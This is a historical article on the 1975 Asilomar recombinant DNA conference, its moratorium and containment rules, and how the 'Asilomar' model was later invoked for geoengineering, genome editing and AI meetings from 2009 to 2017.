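# The "Asilomar moment" in debates about artificial intelligence

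## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the 1975 conference

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), an "Asilomar moment" is a point at which the speaker thinks the field needs, or is already having, its own version of a famous 1975 scientific meeting. That meeting, the International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules, is commonly called Asilomar after its venue, the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California. Molecular biologists met there for four days that February to decide how to resume genetic research that they had partly halted the summer before. Since about 2015, AI researchers, company leaders, journalists and officials have called for an Asilomar for AI, claimed to have held one, or ruled one out. The lessons they draw from the comparison depend on what they think the biologists did, and in what order.

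### Recombinant DNA and containment

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms into a molecule that a living cell can copy. In *The Manipulation of Genes*, an article for general readers, the Stanford geneticist Stanley Cohen pointed out that natural barriers normally keep unrelated organisms from exchanging genes. To get around these barriers, researchers use an enzyme that cuts DNA at a particular short sequence and leaves "sticky" ends. Any two pieces with matching ends will pair up, whatever species they came from, and a second enzyme seals the join. Researchers usually attach the foreign piece to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, and put the ring into *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium. As the bacteria multiply, they copy the foreign piece too. This process, which biologists call cloning, produces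 enough identical material to study.

Strains of *E. coli* also live in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A harmful gene inserted into *E. coli* might therefore spread beyond the laboratory. To contain this risk, biologists used physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and air locks, and biological barriers, which were host organisms weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory.

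### Berg's experiment and Pollack's objection

Concern about recombinant DNA began with one planned experiment. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamster cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz intended to splice SV40 DNA into a plasmid and grow it in *E. coli*. In June 1971 she described the plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where the virologist Robert Pollack was an instructor. Pollack feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might give people cancer, and he telephoned Berg to ask him to stop.

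*Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) includes part of a letter that Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, drafted that month for *Science* and *Nature*. In it, they called the dangers of such work "immense" and proposed that scientists give up part of their right to follow their curiosity. They never sent it, because they thought the laboratory's director, James Watson, might retaliate.

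Berg was at first annoyed. He then consulted colleagues and friends, and found that he could not rule the danger out. In a television interview quoted in the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast that draws on tapes of the 1975 conference, he explained that he would have accepted the risk for himself but doubted his right to accept it for the people around him. He halted the work in December 1971. By then, according to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, his laboratory had already joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid in a test tube, but nobody had put the product into a living cell. (The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* has Berg never intending to place the molecules in bacteria. Yi, who reconstructed Mertz's project in detail, and Pollack both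 describe that step as the plan, and their version is the more credible one.)

Berg's restraint applied only to his own laboratory, and joining DNA was getting easier. In 1972 Mertz and another Stanford biochemist, Ronald Davis, found a way to do it with two enzymes instead of the six needed before. Mertz made new SV40 hybrids this way and sterilised them in an autoclave without trying to clone them.

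In January 1973 Berg and others convened a first meeting at Asilomar, on the hazards of laboratory work with tumour viruses. It was smaller than the 1975 conference and is often forgotten. The participants disagreed about how much danger was tolerable. Berg compared doing nothing to playing Russian roulette with other people's health, while Francis Black of Yale argued that even five or ten deaths might be a small sacrifice for controlling cancer. Yi adds that when Berg had his own staff tested for antibodies to SV40, all of them had been exposed to the virus, though none had fallen ill.

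### From a letter of concern to a moratorium

The next alarm followed a successful experiment in March 1973, when Cohen and Herbert Boyer, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco, joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and got *E. coli* to copy the result. Boyer described the work in June at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, an annual specialists' meeting in New Hampshire. Most of those present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, the body that advises the US government on science. In that letter, the two chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), warned that some hybrid molecules were "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public". They asked for a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines if needed, but did not ask researchers to stop their experiments.

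Research then moved faster than the Academy's response. By October 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to copy frog DNA in bacteria, the first animal DNA to be cloned. Other laboratories wrote and telephoned to ask for the plasmids. Berg, now chairing the Academy's committee, later recalled callers who described alarming experiments and had plainly not thought about the risk. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them wanted to do the tumour-virus work he had given up.

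The committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. On 26 July *Science* carried its letter, with eleven signatures that included those of Cohen, Boyer and Watson. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

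- Type 1 was the making of new plasmids that might carry antibiotic resistance or toxin genes into bacterial strains that lacked them. It also took in new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with those combinations already existed in nature.
- Type 2 was the joining of DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they caused cancer, to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid. Berg's abandoned SV40 experiment belonged here.

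The letter made a milder request about a further class of work. It said that plans to link animal DNA to plasmids or bacterial viruses should be "carefully weighed", because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. It left such work, which included Morrow's frog experiment, to the judgement of the scientists doing it. It placed no restriction on joining, for example, the DNA of two harmless bacteria in a way that added no resistance or toxin. The National Library of Medicine describes the letter as a request for a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which makes it sound much broader than it was.

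The signatories wanted the halt to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and had reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". To that end, they requested an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research, and an international meeting early the following year. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". The word "moratorium" does not appear in the letter. Other people supplied it, and the historian Matthew Cobb, in an interview with the Science History Institute, traces it to the debates over atomic weapons.

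*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that scientists universally kept to the moratorium, and the National Library of Medicine reports the same. The letter provided for no inspections or penalties, so these reports can only mean that nobody is known to have broken the moratorium.

### The conference of February 1975

The meeting requested in the letter ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg organised it with David Baltimore of MIT, Sydney Brenner of the British Medical Research Council, Richard Roblin of Harvard and Maxine Singer of the NIH, who had co-written the 1973 letter. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. Attendance was by invitation, and most invitees either did this research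 or knew something useful about its hazards.

Before the conference, small working groups had each drafted proposals for assessing the risks in one area, such as plasmids, animal viruses or the DNA of higher organisms. The organisers kept human genetic engineering, commerce and biological weapons off the agenda, and much of the programme was ordinary science. In their free hours, some participants held unscheduled workshops on how to build weakened bacteria. The conference's most hopeful idea came from these workshops: altering *E. coli* so that it died outside the laboratory, which would make an escape matter much less.

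On the third evening, after lawyers had warned the scientists about their liability, the organisers drafted a provisional statement. The next morning the participants argued over it section by section, amended it and voted by show of hands, with a few dissenting. The organisers reported overwhelming support for letting most of the research proceed under safeguards, and nearly unanimous agreement that every experiment must have adequate containment. They then revised the text to reflect the votes and written comments, and the Academy's executive committee approved the final version on 20 May.

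The moratorium began in July 1974, and the conference ended it seven months later. Grace gives this order correctly, but it is easy to reverse. Even Yi writes in his introduction that the participants of 1975 called for a voluntary pause, although his own narrative later places the moratorium in the previous year. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) confirms the order, describing the question before the participants as whether the "pause" of July 1974 should end and, if so, how the work could go on with minimal risk.

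### Matching safeguards to risk

The conference's recommendations rested on two principles. Containment should be part of the design of every experiment, and its strictness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Nobody could measure that risk yet, and the summary statement said the first estimates would be "difficult and intuitive". It therefore recommended four levels of containment, with strict standards at the start that scientists could revise up or down as they learned more.

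| Level | Experiments it was meant for | Laboratory | Host bacteria and vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry the foreign DNA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Ordinary clinical practice: lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | New kinds of organism, but no sign that the added DNA makes them appreciably more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Existing ones, then safer ones as they become available |
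| Moderate | A real chance of producing an agent that could cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure kept below that outside | Only those with a markedly reduced ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Possible harm severe enough to threaten staff or the public | Air locks, changes of clothing, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Only rigorously tested ones whose growth can be confined to the laboratory |

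Under the statement, splicing random fragments of a monkey's whole DNA into plasmids and growing them in *E. coli* counted as a moderate-risk experiment, because warm-blooded vertebrates, especially primates, were judged more likely than other higher organisms to carry hidden virus genomes that could harm people. The laboratory needed gloves, filters and low air pressure, as well as a weakened host and vector. Once it had fully characterised a fragment, it could handle that fragment under the easier rules for purified pieces of virus DNA. Those rules allowed work with existing vectors at the moderate level, and at the low level once safer vectors became available. Random fragments of frog DNA started at low risk, provided that the frog made no dangerous product such as a toxin.

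This scale now covered most of the work that the 1974 letter had asked scientists to defer. Scientists could join animal-virus DNA to bacterial plasmids, Berg's original idea, under moderate containment with weakened hosts. Adding new antibiotic resistance to bacteria that caused human disease required moderate or high containment, depending on how virulent the bacteria were.

Three kinds of experiment stayed barred for the time being, because the authors thought that no existing containment was good enough for them:

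- cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms;
- cloning DNA that contained toxin genes;
- growing more than 10 litres of culture with recombinant DNA able to make products harmful to people, animals or plants.

The moratorium ended conditionally, and to some laboratories it did not seem to have ended. The weakened bacteria required at the moderate level were still under development in February 1975. Under the letter, a scientist who wanted to clone monkey DNA had been asked only to think carefully first, but now had to wait for a suitable host. On the conference tapes, one speaker objects: "This is a moratorium now to which no end can be seen at all". Cohen likened the talk of safer vectors to waiting for the Messiah.

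### The NIH guidelines of 1976

The statement had no legal force. It offered guidance to individual scientists until national bodies wrote their own codes. In the United States, this was the job of the NIH, whose advisory committee debated three versions of the rules over the next sixteen months. A second committee, which included consultants on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, advised the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, on whether the draft struck the right balance between protecting the public and pursuing new knowledge. Fredrickson issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) noted that they replaced the recommendations of the 1975 conference, which would have allowed research under less strict conditions.

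The guidelines kept the principle of matching containment to risk, and assigned each permitted type of experiment one grade for physical containment and another for biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, which was standard microbiological practice, to P4, which required the air locks and exit showers of laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. Biological containment ran from EK1, an ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. According to the National Library of Medicine, the middle grade, EK2, required bacteria altered so that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required the same bacteria, with their safety confirmed in feeding tests on animals.

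At first these rules bound only research that the NIH supported. Other federal agencies later agreed to adopt them (Congressional Research Service, 1982), and each agency could enforce them on the scientists it funded. The rules never became law, although legislators proposed several bills and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up its own citizens' board. Private companies did not have to comply, though Grace found that they generally did. Funding conditions did not guarantee compliance, and Yi notes a breach of the rules at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene. The NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years, as experience suggested that the dangers were small.

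## How the 1975 conference became a model for other fields

By 2000, high-school students were doing the basic recombinant DNA experiments that had once alarmed Berg and his colleagues, and the name "Asilomar" had acquired a broader meaning. *Gene Therapy Called Too Risky* (Los Angeles Times, 2000), a report on the conference's twenty-fifth anniversary, compared the name to "Potsdam", which also stands for the decisions made there. It added that historians and regulators spoke of an "Asilomar process", in which scientists restrict their own research before a government can do so.

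Other writers have defined "Asilomar" differently. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who addressed the scientists in 1975, wrote in an op-ed, excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project as *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), that it became shorthand for "the social responsibility of science". The journalist Jon Cohen, whom Wain-Hobson quotes in *Spineless. Again*, used it in 2025 for attempts at self-governance. These meanings differ because scientists can behave responsibly without writing any rules, and they can write rules mainly to keep legislators from doing so.

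Asilomar's name has also been used to reproach scientists. Pollack's *Crafting a Consensus on Therapeutic Cloning* told American scientists that they seemed to have lost their chance to win government support for cloning research aimed at new treatments. He contrasted this with the events that followed his own telephone call to Berg.

### Three accounts of what happened in 1975

Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University who helped to organise the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, told Michigan Public (2025) that the conference has become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke "in all these different ways". In his opening address to that meeting, which Cernea Clark (2025) describes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, he distinguished three competing accounts:

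- The conference was a model of self-governance and ethical responsibility.
- It harmed scientists by needlessly casting doubt on their work and disrupting it.
- It was an exclusive, self-serving attempt by an elite to escape regulation and oversight.

The first account comes mostly from the people who ran the conference. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that the conference opened an exceptional era for science and for public discussion of science policy. In his lecture *Asilomar*, Baltimore (2017) called it a landmark in the social responsibility of scientists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 8.0* presents the same view to students, crediting the scientists with earning the public's trust by stepping back from exciting experiments. As evidence, the module quotes the opinion of Berg, one of the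 conference's organisers.

James Watson came to hold the second account, although he had signed the 1974 letter. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, recalls him heckling at the conference that nobody could even measure the risks. Watson thought there was no danger and that everyone should get on with their experiments. The biology blog Sandwalk (2007) made the complaint more fully, arguing that scientists knew by 1980 that recombinant DNA was harmless, but strict, legally enforced rules were already in place. In the United States, at least, the NIH guidelines never had the force of law.

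The best evidence for the second account comes from Berg. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, an essay for the Nobel Foundation, Berg (2004) conceded that the scientists who had seen no danger now appeared to have been right. Researchers had since done hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. Berg still thought the caution had been worthwhile, because few data were available in 1975 to show that the work was safe, and because scientists had gained public trust and avoided restrictive national legislation by speaking openly about the risks. A reader can therefore accept Watson's view of the danger and still think the moratorium was sensible given what the participants knew.

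The third account is almost as old as the conference. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes him and argues that many American biomedical scientists used self-regulation as a tactic to hold off legislation. In an article for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society as *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut wrote that this approach may protect scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually produces distrust.

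Congress passed no law restricting the research, which Berg considered one of the conference's achievements and his critics consider one of its faults. Cobb reports that a few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to discover that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, were secretly seeking a patent on a key recombinant DNA technique. Cobb argues that if this had come out at the time, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich quick. Berg's horror suggests that money was not his own motive, but the patent effort supports the critics by showing that some of the institutions involved had a financial interest in the research going ahead.

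In a statement quoted in KION's *The spirit of Asilomar lives on 50 years later*, the organisers of the 2025 meeting said that some laureates from 1975 had tried to "bury Asilomar". The organisers suggested that the conference might be about the dispute over its meaning more than anything else.

### The anniversary meeting of 2000

Scientists and scholars had already argued over that meaning at the same site in February 2000, when Capron brought more than 60 of them from the United States and Europe together for a three-day symposium. He kept the rule of attendance by invitation, and many of the original organisers returned. *A DNA Summit*, a piece in the magazine The Scientist, had criticised that rule in advance. It called for a second conference that would include the lay public, and expressed disappointment that the plan was for a gathering of original participants, historians and other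 guests.

Capron brought together a wider range of expertise for the 2000 meeting, with philosophers, historians, ethicists, legal scholars and government officials taking part alongside the scientists. The agenda was also wider, covering genetically modified food, gene therapy and the influence of business on research. Unlike the participants in 1975, those in 2000 had no moratorium to lift and were not considering just one technique.

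Some of them still wanted restraint. An 18-year-old volunteer had died in a gene therapy experiment the previous autumn, and Baltimore, by then president of the California Institute of Technology, said it was too early to test the technique on people. The Los Angeles Times reported that he saw no value so far in roughly 300 human studies. His objection concerned patients and the quality of the evidence, which the containment rules he had helped write in 1975 did not address.

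*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical study of the Asilomar tradition, reports that participants at the 2000 meeting agreed the original model was no longer appropriate. The study gives three reasons. Opinion on biotechnology had become so polarised that consensus was difficult or impossible. The disputes over genetically modified food in the 1990s had shown that scientists could not settle public concern by promising containment, because people also objected to the commercial, ethical and social consequences. Commercial interests in genetics also created conflicts of interest that undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

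The newspaper reported less agreement at the time. Maxine Singer argued that the public would have been more accepting of genetically modified food if agricultural scientists had held a conference like the one in 1975 and agreed on the risks. The scientists present generally defended self-governance, while other scholars objected that it avoided open public dialogue. The participants seem to have agreed that genetics had changed, above all through the rise of commercial biotechnology, but they remained divided, largely by profession, over whether scientists should still take the lead.

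### Berg's verdict

Berg took up the same question in his 2004 essay, and his reasons for the conference's success also made him doubt that anyone could repeat it. He gave most weight to the fact that the scientists doing the experiments had raised the alarm themselves, despite having every incentive to keep quiet. This gave them credibility they would have lacked if a reporter or a disaffected colleague had exposed the danger. Journalists at the conference could also report the quarrels as freely as the conclusions.

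The subject and the timing also helped. The organisers confined the agenda to risks to health and the environment, on which scientists could offer expert judgement. The participants had reason to compromise because they wanted the research to continue and did not want others to write the rules. They also acted quickly and, in Berg's view, settled the matter before an "entrenched, intransigent and chronic opposition" could form.

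He thought the controversies of 2004 were different in kind. Economic self-interest and religious or ethical conviction divided people so deeply over embryonic stem cells, genetic testing, gene therapy and genetically modified crops that they had little incentive to compromise. He concluded that an Asilomar-type conference on such questions would fail, and that perhaps only majority votes in the political process could settle them.

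Berg held to this view in a 2008 essay for Nature. He presented the conference as a success that had let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health". Jasanoff and colleagues later criticised this wording for implying that scientists have a right to push research to its limits. But Berg doubted that the success would be repeated. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* quotes a sentence from the essay in which he wrote that a conference seeking consensus among such contentious views would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation". He had used almost the same words four years earlier.

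Berg overstates the contrast between 1975 and the present in two respects. The conference did not settle the matter as promptly as he remembered. According to the Los Angeles Times, publicity about the meeting and its guidelines helped set off a public controversy that lasted into the early 1980s. Recombinant DNA also involved economic self-interest, as the patent application shows, although the public did not yet know about it. His point about the type of question holds up better, because biologists could grade laboratory hazards and match safeguards to them, but no such scale exists for a disagreement about the moral status of an embryo.

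### Synthetic biology, geoengineering and genome editing

Other fields borrowed the model despite these doubts. Blue and Hogan call the later attempts "Asilomar+", or "self-regulation plus". Experts still took the lead in these, but they paid more attention to ethics and to people outside the laboratory.

Researchers in synthetic biology design and build biological systems. In 2004, Science published a news article by Dan Ferber titled "Time for a Synthetic Biology Asilomar?". People were still asking whether the field should borrow the 1975 model, so they had little beyond the name to compare with the original conference.

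In March 2010, nearly 200 experts met for five days at the Asilomar conference grounds, the site of the 1975 conference, to discuss how research on geoengineering should proceed. Geoengineering is deliberate intervention in the climate, for instance by making the Earth reflect more sunlight. A report on Big Think at the time described the parallel with 1975 as intentional, and some people called the meeting "Asilomar 2.0".

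The organisers copied the venue, the gathering of experts and the aim of agreeing on norms before large experiments began. The 1975 statement had set detailed safeguards for each level of risk, but the 2010 report made five broad recommendations: promote collective benefit, establish responsibility and liability, conduct research openly and cooperatively, assess it repeatedly, and involve the public and obtain its consent. The 1975 statement had no counterpart to the last of these. Containment could not be used for experiments that altered the sunlight reaching the Earth, because they have to take place outdoors.

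Scientists working on human genome editing followed the 1975 pattern more closely. The tool CRISPR had made it much cheaper and easier to change DNA at a chosen point, and researchers could foresee altering embryos in ways that later generations would inherit. In 2015 Jennifer Doudna, who had helped develop CRISPR, convened a meeting in Napa, California. According to an article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, she took the 1975 conference as her template. The article wrongly places the moratorium at the conference, a common mistake. Berg helped organise the Napa meeting, and that March he and Baltimore were among the scientists who called in Science for a worldwide moratorium on heritable changes to the human genome. The US National Academies then announced an international summit for later that year, citing the 1975 conference as a precedent.

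Specialists again raised the alarm, published a call for restraint and arranged a larger meeting, but they changed who took part and what was open for discussion. Bioethicists and legal experts joined the scientists at the first meeting, and the Academies put ethical, legal and policy questions on the summit's agenda, whereas the 1975 organisers had kept human genetic engineering off theirs. Capron thought this was still not enough, writing in the op-ed excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project that a group dominated by scientists was "too self-interested and unrepresentative" to decide such matters.

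Berg's participation is striking because in 2004 he had named germ-line gene therapy, which also makes heritable changes, as a subject the Asilomar model could not resolve. He may have thought a pause was worth requesting even if consensus was unlikely. Scientists had apparently all kept to the 1974 pause, but three years after the Napa meeting, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui broke the new one by editing human embryos, and twin girls were born.

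### Greely's definition of an Asilomar

In the spring of 2015, soon after the genome-editing proposal, Henry Greely of Stanford Law School tried to count how many Asilomars there had been. In *On Asilomars*, a post on the law school's website, he proposed defining an Asilomar as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their research until a meeting can try to sort out the issues. He counted at least two, with several other contenders, but described his thoughts as "very lightly researched".

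| Case | Call for a halt | Meeting | Greely's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers asked for one in July 1974 | February 1975 | An Asilomar |
| Human reproductive cloning | Scientists almost universally condemned it, but Greely recalled no formal call | None that he recalled | A "partial Asilomar" |
| Geoengineering | No express call that he could find | March 2010 | An Asilomar |
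| Experiments that give viruses new abilities | The US government halted funding in October 2014 | Much public and expert discussion | A "kind of" Asilomar, but from the top down |
| Heritable human genome editing | Researchers asked for one in March 2015 | Still to come | Possibly the third |
| Sending messages to possible alien civilisations | 28 people active in the field asked for worldwide debate first | Still to come | A candidate |

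Greely's count of two depends on geoengineering, which doesn't fit his definition. He acknowledged that, as far as he could tell, the 2010 meeting did not expressly call for a moratorium on research. He counted it by treating a National Research Council report of February 2015 as a sequel, since the report strongly discouraged anyone from using techniques that reflect sunlight. But his definition requires the halt to come before the meeting, and this advice came five years after it. The advice also applied to using the techniques, while the report recommended careful research on them. Greely seems to have counted the 2010 meeting because of its location, since he called it part of a "literal" Asilomar process.

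If geoengineering is excluded, recombinant DNA is the only completed case on Greely's list that fits his own definition. Genome editing is a plausible second, but it was still under way when he wrote. Greely warned that "a couple of examples" were too few to support any conclusion about whether the process works.

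## AI meetings and official texts that took the Asilomar name

AI researchers met at Asilomar in February 2009, a year before geoengineering researchers did. Some of the people involved in the 2009 AI meeting helped to organise a conference in Puerto Rico in 2015 and another at Asilomar in 2017. The Asilomar AI Principles take their name from the 2017 conference. Since then, "Asilomar" in the AI field can also mean that conference and its principles, which involved no halt to research and no rules for laboratories.

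### The AAAI panel of 2009

The 2009 meeting was part of a study that Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. He led the study with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. In its published terms of reference, AAAI asked the panel to separate myth from reality in public anxieties about AI, and to consider whether researchers needed guidelines and whether policies should constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems.

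The panel worked in three groups for several months before meeting in person. AAAI's web page for the study, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, lists 25 participants and names 19 people in a group photograph taken at Asilomar on 21–22 February.

The organisers chose the venue partly for its history, but accounts differ on how much this mattered. *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (The New York Times, July 2009) reported that the group had "purposefully evoked" the 1975 conference. A month later, the chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), wrote in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that they had picked Asilomar "primarily because it is simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They added that they had also wanted its "broad symbolism".

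They had borrowed the general aim of social responsibility from the molecular biologists, along with the idea of a short, clear report that scientists and the public could both use. "However, the symbolism stops there", they wrote. The biologists had met during a moratorium, when a new technique was developing fast. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers found the pace somewhat disappointing.

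The chairs knew their reasons better than a newspaper could, but they were writing after the press had made the comparison and may have wanted to play it down because it suggested a field in crisis. Selman later put the link more strongly in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a January 2015 talk, where he described the 2009 meeting as "modeled after" the 1975 conference. History was probably a real but secondary reason for the choice, and neither chair used it to argue for a halt.

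The panel's conclusions gave no grounds for one. Its members were sceptical that AI would bring about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. For the nearer term, they recommended work on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on defences against criminals who might build AI into malicious software. The group on law and ethics discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system causes unforeseen harm.

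The terms of reference had raised the idea of research guidelines, but the interim report proposed none. Horvitz told The New York Times that some research might take place in a high-security laboratory, similar to the containment measures of 1975, but the report did not include this idea. One group instead suggested explaining to people outside the field why radical outcomes were unlikely. *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, an essay critical of such reassurance, quotes the suggestion as an example.

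The New York Times headline, about machines outsmarting people, could easily have given readers a different impression, although the article correctly reported that the researchers had generally discounted the idea of a centralised superintelligence. Campbell (2009) wrote in *Smart machines*, in New Scientist, that leading researchers were concerned enough about AI's potential impact to have spent the past year discussing the risks.

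The New York Times also asked Paul Berg, who said scientists should engage the public before opposition hardened, as it had over genetically modified food. "If you wait too long and the sides become entrenched", he said, "then it is very difficult." He did not recommend a moratorium or safety rules for AI. Five years earlier, he had also given speed as one reason why the 1975 conference succeeded.

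The panel's work became known informally as the "AAAI Asilomar Study", so the name was in use in AI well before 2017. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) explained that he had arranged for Stanford University to host a century-long programme, with a new study every five years, because many of the questions were too difficult to address in a single setting. The memo traces the programme to the 2009 meeting but does not mention 1975. The biologists of 1974 had accepted a delay because they could not rule out a danger, whereas Horvitz argued that delays in putting useful AI to work were already causing deaths and financial losses, and that these harms would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised.

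### The Puerto Rico conference and the 2015 open letter

By January 2015 many AI researchers had changed their minds about the pace of progress. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, gathered about 80 people in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference on the future of AI. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Horvitz, Selman, the physicist Max Tegmark and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind among the members of the organising committee. Unlike the 1975 Asilomar meeting, the conference was closed to journalists, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission.

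Selman's slides from this conference contain an early comparison between AI and recombinant DNA by someone who had organised a meeting at Asilomar. He recalled a general feeling in 2009 that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside the field, and panel members found them alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers thought progress was accelerating dramatically, mainly because machines were starting to "see" and "hear". Researchers had spent decades developing planning and reasoning methods for systems that could barely perceive their surroundings, and now they could connect those methods to the real world.

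Slow progress had been the main reason the chairs gave in 2009 for limiting the comparison with 1975, and it no longer held. Selman still thought the two cases differed, but he now gave other reasons:

- Recombinant DNA experiments carried immediate risks for researchers and the population.
- Containment and other physical safety measures, including a ban on certain experiments, went a significant way towards dealing with those risks.

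The first point is too strong, because the letter of July 1974 had described the risks as potential, not demonstrated. The biologists did have a clear idea of how harm might happen, with a bacterium escaping from a particular laboratory. Selman's second point is better. He suggested that AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, because face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed autonomous systems. He thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, either by proving mathematically that a system would stay within set limits or by having a separate AI module monitor it as it ran. Such safeguards have something in common with the weakened bacteria of 1975.

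Selman's guess about weapons was a good one. That July the institute published an open letter calling for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by the end of the year, according to the institute's annual review, *2015* (Conn, 2015).

The letter from the Puerto Rico conference itself made a much milder request. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, summarised it as saying that rapid progress had made it timely to research how to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. Nearly everyone at the conference signed the letter, and thousands of others followed. The entrepreneur Elon Musk then promised the institute $10 million for AI safety research, and by July it had awarded about $7 million to 37 teams. The signatories were asking scientists to start new experiments rather than put certain ones off, as the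 1974 letter had. That request probably required little sacrifice from the signatories, and some of them stood to receive grants.

After the institute released its 2023 letter calling for a pause, Anthony Aguirre, one of its founders, said the mood in Puerto Rico had been collegial. "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another," he said in the magazine article *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*.

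### The Asilomar AI Principles

The institute held its next conference, Beneficial AI 2017, at Asilomar from 5 to 8 January 2017, after a workshop for the researchers it had funded. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the programme and the attendees' names. The caption to the group photograph and a list of people missing from it account for 157 people, one unidentified. A few speakers, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, appear in neither, so the total was probably about 160, about as many as in 1975. Figures above 1,000 make sense only as counts of the people who signed the principles afterwards.

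AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell, made up a large part of the group. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever came from OpenAI, then a young research laboratory. The programme also included economists, philosophers, lawyers, and speakers from Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union. The group was broader than in 1975, but the institute still decided whom to invite, and critics later objected that the process was closed. Participants had an informal confidentiality agreement, which the institute called a "FrieNDA", and the institute released talks only with the speaker's approval.

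Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers developed a list of principles to find out whether the AI community shared a vision for the technology. They read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions about how people should manage it. They drafted principles from the overlaps, then surveyed the attendees before the conference for improvements and additions. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list, proposed new principles and rewrote existing ones, sometimes leaving several competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

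Of the 23 principles that remained, five concern research, thirteen ethics and values, and five longer-term issues such as superintelligence. Some address the same worries as later debates about slowing AI down. Principle 5 reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number.

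The text does not describe these measures or name anyone to enforce them. Biologists could look up in the 1975 statement whether a particular experiment required gloves or an air lock, but an AI researcher in 2017 could agree with Principle 22 without knowing whether it applied to her own system.

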